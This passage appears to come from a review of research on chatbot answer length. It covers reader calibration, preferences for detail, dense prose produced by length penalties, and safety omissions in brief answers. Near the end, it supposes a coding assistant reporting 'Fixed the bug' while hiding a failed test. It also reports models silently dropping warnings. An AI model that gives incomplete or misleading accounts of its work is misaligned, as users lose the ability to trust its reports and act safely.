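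Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a reader rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about the answers' reliability that readers weren't getting.

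The scores were low partly because the researchers varied how confident the model sounded regardless of its actual confidence, so its tone didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. The participants also lacked expert knowledge and didn't look anything up. But a separate group who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only slightly higher, at about 0.59 to 0.60.

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers more than length did. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the model's tone matched its actual confidence, readers were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. "I am not sure" is only four words, so a developer who removes every hedge to shorten answers saves very little text and loses something useful to readers.

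Longer answers don't always persuade people more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of warm and personalised answers with about 400 participants, found that neither length nor readability predicted how much people were persuaded. However, the study didn't vary length by itself, because personalising the answers also made them 21 words longer and easier to read. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is therefore better evidence about length, at least for readers who are judging whether an answer is correct.

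### When people prefer more or less detail

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Each person saw up to four models answer the same request and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length was most strongly linked to the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others for the same request scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote it. The corresponding differences were 3.7 points for relevance to the request and 1.9 for lists and headings. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual, which fits the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

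These answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. Someone who prefers 100 words to 50 may not prefer 1,000 to 500. The ratings also can't show whether people liked the length itself or the extra content. Later in a conversation, when both answers came from the same model, the longer one's advantage fell to 1.8 points.

Length mattered more for long requests and conversations about controversial topics, and more to some people than to others. A software search of participants' written comments found that 24% asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. The search missed around four in five such requests, so the real figures are probably much higher.

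People who asked for shorter answers showed a weaker preference for longer ones in their other conversations. The effect was modest for most of them, but the researchers estimated that someone who asked for brevity every time would have roughly no preference for longer answers. By contrast, the importance people gave to general qualities such as factuality or creativity did not predict how they felt about length. Comments like "that was too long" would therefore be more useful for adapting a chatbot's answers than a questionnaire about values.

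People can also say they value longer answers but read only parts of them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a small study in which people discussed health questions with a chatbot that ended some answers with a question. With the version that gave longer answers, participants often scanned for the relevant part. Only one in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions, and some hadn't noticed them. In an earlier study with different participants, who more often read the whole answer, nearly everyone had answered the questions. Yet when asked about length, people tended to say they valued the longer, fuller answers.

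### Why a short answer can be hard to read

Compare two invented sentences about boiling an egg:

> If you live high up, boil the egg for longer, because water boils at a lower temperature there.

> Altitude boiling-point drop eats yolk-setting heat; extend.

The first has 18 words and the second has seven. At 240 words a minute, the first takes 4.5 seconds to read. The second is 61% shorter, but it saves time only if the reader needs less than about 0.6 seconds per word, including any time spent rereading to work out what "drop" refers to, what "eats" means and what to extend.

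Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier research on reading has linked to this kind of effort. Most of them save words:

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader down |
|---|---|---|
| Clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to work out the action |
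| Thing doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal meaning makes no sense |
| Stack of nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out how the nouns group together |
| Related words far apart | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader has to hold "had" in mind until "claims" |
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

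The researchers collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier in 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi. The researchers compared these with human writing from film subtitles, a technical forum, Wikipedia and 2,934 good student essays. All nine stronger models used more rare word sequences than people did, and more often gave verbs like "eat" a thing as their subject. Most also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and, in conversation, left out "that" more often.

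Some of this could reflect subject matter, since film dialogue differs from advice about renting a flat. Clark and colleagues therefore used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the features became rarer, so the models could have said nearly the same things more plainly. But translation programs tend to reword any text using common phrases, so putting the human texts through the same process would have made a better comparison. The small Llama models' text changed much less, which suggests that this tendency isn't the whole explanation.

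No human readers took part in the study, which is an important gap. It counts features that slowed readers in other experiments, but some of its examples are easy to follow. Nobody had asked the models to be brief, either, so the study doesn't show that shortening an answer makes it denser.

### Whether training causes dense prose

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on checkable tasks makes chatbot answers denser. People write to be understood, but a program that checks a mathematical result gives the same reward whether or not anyone could follow the text. If training also discourages long outputs, it may favour packing more information into fewer tokens.

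The best evidence from finished models comes from Olmo 3, because versions from several stages of its training are public. Rare word sequences were more common in the chat version than in the pretrained version, and more common still in the reasoning version, which resembled the frontier models. This fits the theory, but the versions also differ in other parts of their training.

To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. A correct sentence earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty λ for each token. Many sentences had two correct forms, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote", which differ by one token. If the two forms are equally good, the best policy multiplies the odds of the shorter one by

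e^(λ × tokens saved ÷ β)

where β is again the price of moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a penalty of 0.01 raises an even chance of the shorter form to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%. With β at zero, nothing holds the model back. In those runs, every penalty that the researchers tried led the model to drop "that" more than 98% of the time. Human writers vary, and they tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict.

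The habit spread to some sentences that were not part of the training, such as "sure the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. The researchers tested four, and only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when β was zero. The model did not learn to replace "in order to" with "to", although that would have saved two tokens.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can teach a model to drop optional words, but not that it produces stacked nouns or conversations that keep referring back to themselves. It also penalised the visible sentence directly, whereas in a reasoning model much of the pressure to be brief applies to hidden reasoning and would have to carry over into the answer. Clark and colleagues had no access to the training of the commercial models. Preference training could have encouraged some of the same habits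 if raters found vivid phrases clever, and models may also pick them up from other models' text.

More capable training doesn't inevitably produce dense prose, either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, eight of them by a clear margin. Anthropic evidently changed something, though it's unclear from the study whether it was the reward, the example answers or something else.

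### What short answers leave out

Unlike a confusing sentence, a missing warning is invisible to the reader. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured how often short answers omit something that could change the user's decision. The test has 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, each with two or three points that the answer should include. The models also received a few facts about the user. In some runs, these included a line saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers", which a chatbot with a memory might save from an earlier conversation. In others, the user added "Please keep it simple" to the question.

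The table shows the share of answers that left out at least one important point:

| Model | No preference | Saved preference | Request in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Every model left out more when it had a reason to be brief. When that reason was a saved preference, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

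In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. Without a saved preference, Gemini wrote 333 words and began by warning the user never to run the generator indoors or in the garage because of carbon monoxide. With the preference, it wrote 23 words, telling the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. When the memory also included a preference for no warnings, the whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." A short answer can keep the most important instruction, as the 23-word one did, but that answer didn't explain the danger.

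The answers left out important information mostly because they were shorter. Across the five models, answers written for users presumed to want simplicity or reassurance omitted something important 14 percentage points more often than other answers, but only three points more often than other answers of the same length. The brief answers also left out trade-offs. On questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane, Gemini picked an option without explaining the alternatives in 38% of answers with the saved preference. The models almost never did this without a saved preference.

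Cahyono didn't show that the omissions harm anyone. When another AI model used the answers to make plans, the number of bad plans was about the same in nearly every condition, but a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge and a homeowner may not be able to. AI models also wrote the questions and graded the answers, and the only human reviewer was not an expert in the subjects. But leaving out important advice is a danger in medicine, where omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found.

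Other useful parts of an answer are just as easy to cut, such as the sources a reader needs to check it. A coding assistant might also report "Fixed the bug" without mentioning a failed test, and the user may not discover the problem until later. Cahyono's test doesn't cover either case, so researchers would need to measure separately how often these omissions happen when developers ask for brevity.

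Two remedies reduced omissions to different degrees. Cahyono used a harder version of the test that combined a saved preference, a description of the user as anxious and a request for simplicity. The first remedy told the models never to leave out anything that could change the decision, and to mention in one line if they had omitted details. Unannounced omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the content was still missing. Gemini left out an important point in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points before it saw the user's preferences, then write a short answer that included them. That reduced Gemini's figure to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%, but required one extra call to the model.
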